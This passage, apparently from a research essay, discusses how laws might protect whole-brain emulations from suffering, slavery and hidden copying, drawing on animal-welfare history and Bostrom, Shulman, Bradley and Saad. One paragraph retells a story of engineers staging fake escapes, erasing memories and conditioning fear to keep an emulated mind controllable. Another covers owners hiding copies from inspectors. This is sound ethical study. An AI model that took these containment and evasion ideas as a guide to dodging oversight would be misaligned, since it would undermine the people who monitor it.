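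The treatment of farm animals is the largest example of concern failing to change behaviour. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that factory farming arose even though people thought animals deserved moral concern. Many people who condemn factory farms still buy meat from them. Most American states exempt customary farming practices from their laws against cruelty to animals. A law protecting ems could easily do the same, forbidding torture for fun but allowing whatever was normal in the contract business.

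People sometimes vote for stronger protections than they will pay for voluntarily. In 2008, 63 per cent of California's voters approved a ban on keeping hens in small cages, although most of the eggs Californians bought came from caged hens. A law makes every producer change at once, which gives voters a reason to support it even if paying more for their own eggs would change almost nothing. Surveys may therefore predict how people would vote on em welfare better than what they would buy.

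*What will society think about AI consciousness* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) also uses attitudes to animals as a guide, and stresses economic as well as psychological influences. Ems would have a great advantage over pigs because they could explain what was happening to them, hire lawyers and organise. But ems would do most of the work in Hanson's economy, whereas meat is a small part of a modern one. Some of Caviola and Saad's experts thought people who profited from digital minds might persuade themselves that the minds were not real.

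### What a law would have to cover

Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, show how a firm could mistreat an emulation without wanting to punish her. In their story, a company builds an emulation from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers and must make sure she is not a danger to humanity. Engineers stage fake escapes to see what she would do, erase her memory afterwards, and make her anxious or afraid whenever she has a forbidden thought. Once she is safe, they keep returning her to states in which she works best, such as just after a nap at the end of a holiday. She works without pay and may say she is happy if anyone asks.

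They count ten wrongs in this story: creating her for such a purpose, destroying earlier versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her a political voice. A ban on pain would deal with only one of these, making her suffer. They judge each act by whether it would wrong a human, and conclude that there is a strong presumption against making such minds until somebody finds a way to avoid these wrongs.

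Bostrom and Shulman propose rules for a society that already has digital minds. They argue that if two beings function alike and have the same experiences, they should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The lawyer would then matter as much as the woman she was copied from. They also suggest guarding against manipulation by letting an earlier saved state of a mind examine and veto any later change to that mind.

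They also want governments to regulate copying, so that nobody creates minds whose lives would go badly. This would help with insecurity as well as cruelty. In the contract lawyer example, a limit of 1,440 copies would keep the wage at 125, while unlimited copying would push it down to 100. A safety net would need such a limit too. A government with a million to spend each year could pay the hardware costs of 10,000 ems, but if firms then made another 10,000, it could pay only half of each em's costs.

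Some of these protections conflict. Bradley and Saad think an emulation has an interest in voting, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that anyone who could mass-produce voters could win any election. They conclude that a democracy would have to restrict either copying or the principle of one person, one vote.

A law against slavery would also need to define slavery. One reader of Overcoming Bias argued that an em is a slave if the owner of her hardware will delete her for not working, because a person would be killing her, whereas a man who starves dies of natural causes. By that standard, many of the ems Hanson describes as free could be slaves. A government could require landlords to store the files of ems who cannot pay, which would cost much less than running them. Evicted ems would then be paused, though they might never be run again.

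Another reader argued that ems could be tortured without being enslaved. If the threat of pain made ems more productive, those who agreed to it would outcompete those who refused. The lawyer with no better offer would sign a contract that allowed such threats. A law that freed her from owners but enforced the contract would not protect her from pain.

### Finding copies that run in secret

Owners could hide violations of these rules. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could create, imprison and abuse digital minds invisibly inside a private computer. They compare the safeguards such minds would need to the services that protect children from abuse, and they think governments would have to monitor any hardware that could hold a mind.

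Surveillance on that scale would threaten everybody else's privacy. They propose using an inspector who is herself a digital mind. She would look at everything in the machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then lose her memory of the visit. Inspecting every em for an hour each month would add less than 0.2% to yearly hardware costs.

An owner could show an inspector one contented emulated lawyer and hide twenty others, so the inspector would need to account for all the computing in the building, not just interview the emulations she met. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can always determine what an arbitrary program will do. This rules out a perfect detector of illegal minds, but a government could avoid the problem by allowing large computers to run only programs it had already approved.

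The commenter also objected that encryption now lets a computer work on data without revealing it, even to somebody who inspects the machine. An owner could hide an emulated lawyer this way, but such encryption makes computing much slower. If it made her even ten times as expensive to run, her owner would spend 1,000 a year to get work worth 150. Early ems would also be hard to hide, because each might need thousands of chips. Secret ems would become a bigger problem as hardware and encryption improved.

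### When protection makes slavery more profitable

Hanson argues that a minimum wage for ems could encourage slavery. As in Domar's theory, owners gain more from slavery when free workers earn more. If the law set a minimum wage of 150 a year, employers would hire 1,000 of the contract lawyers instead of 2,250, and each would have 50 left after paying 100 for her hardware. Anybody who secretly ran an unpaid copy would still have to pay for the hardware, but would save the other 50. If the market set the wage at 100, he would save nothing on pay.

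To remove the temptation, a government would need

pF ≥ w − c

where p is the chance each year of catching him, F is the fine for each copy, w is the free wage and c is the cost of hardware. If p is 1 per cent, the fine has to be at least 5,000, or fifty years of hardware costs. A firm that owned little and rented its machines could not pay that, so the government would have to catch offenders more often or send them to prison.

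Hanson's argument applies equally to a limit on copying, since any rule that raises free ems' pay also raises the reward for cheating. The argument is a good reason to pay for inspectors, but it only weakly supports leaving wages at 100. Low wages would reduce the temptation to cheat by making every free lawyer poor, and would still leave the temptation to save on bonuses by using pain.

Owners could also move to a country where mistreating ems was legal. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected the United States and China to produce most early digital minds, but some mentioned ships, space and countries that do outsourced work as other possible locations. Some worried that a moratorium would drive research underground or give an advantage to countries that ignored it. An owner could send an em's file abroad in minutes, whereas a planter who wanted to leave a state that had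 abolished slavery had to move people and buy land.

A government can still ban its citizens from buying work done by mistreated emulations. In 2018 California banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. A ban on emulated work would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can visit a farm, but nobody can tell from a contract who drafted it or how she was treated. Buyers would have to insist on suppliers who let inspectors in.

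Communication delays would help governments protect some ems more than others. A signal that takes a tenth of a second to go abroad and back feels like a delay of 100 seconds to an em who runs at a thousand times human speed. She could draft contracts anywhere, but she could hardly negotiate with ems in another country. Work that depended on fast conversation would have to stay close to other ems, so governments there could set conditions for it without losing the business.
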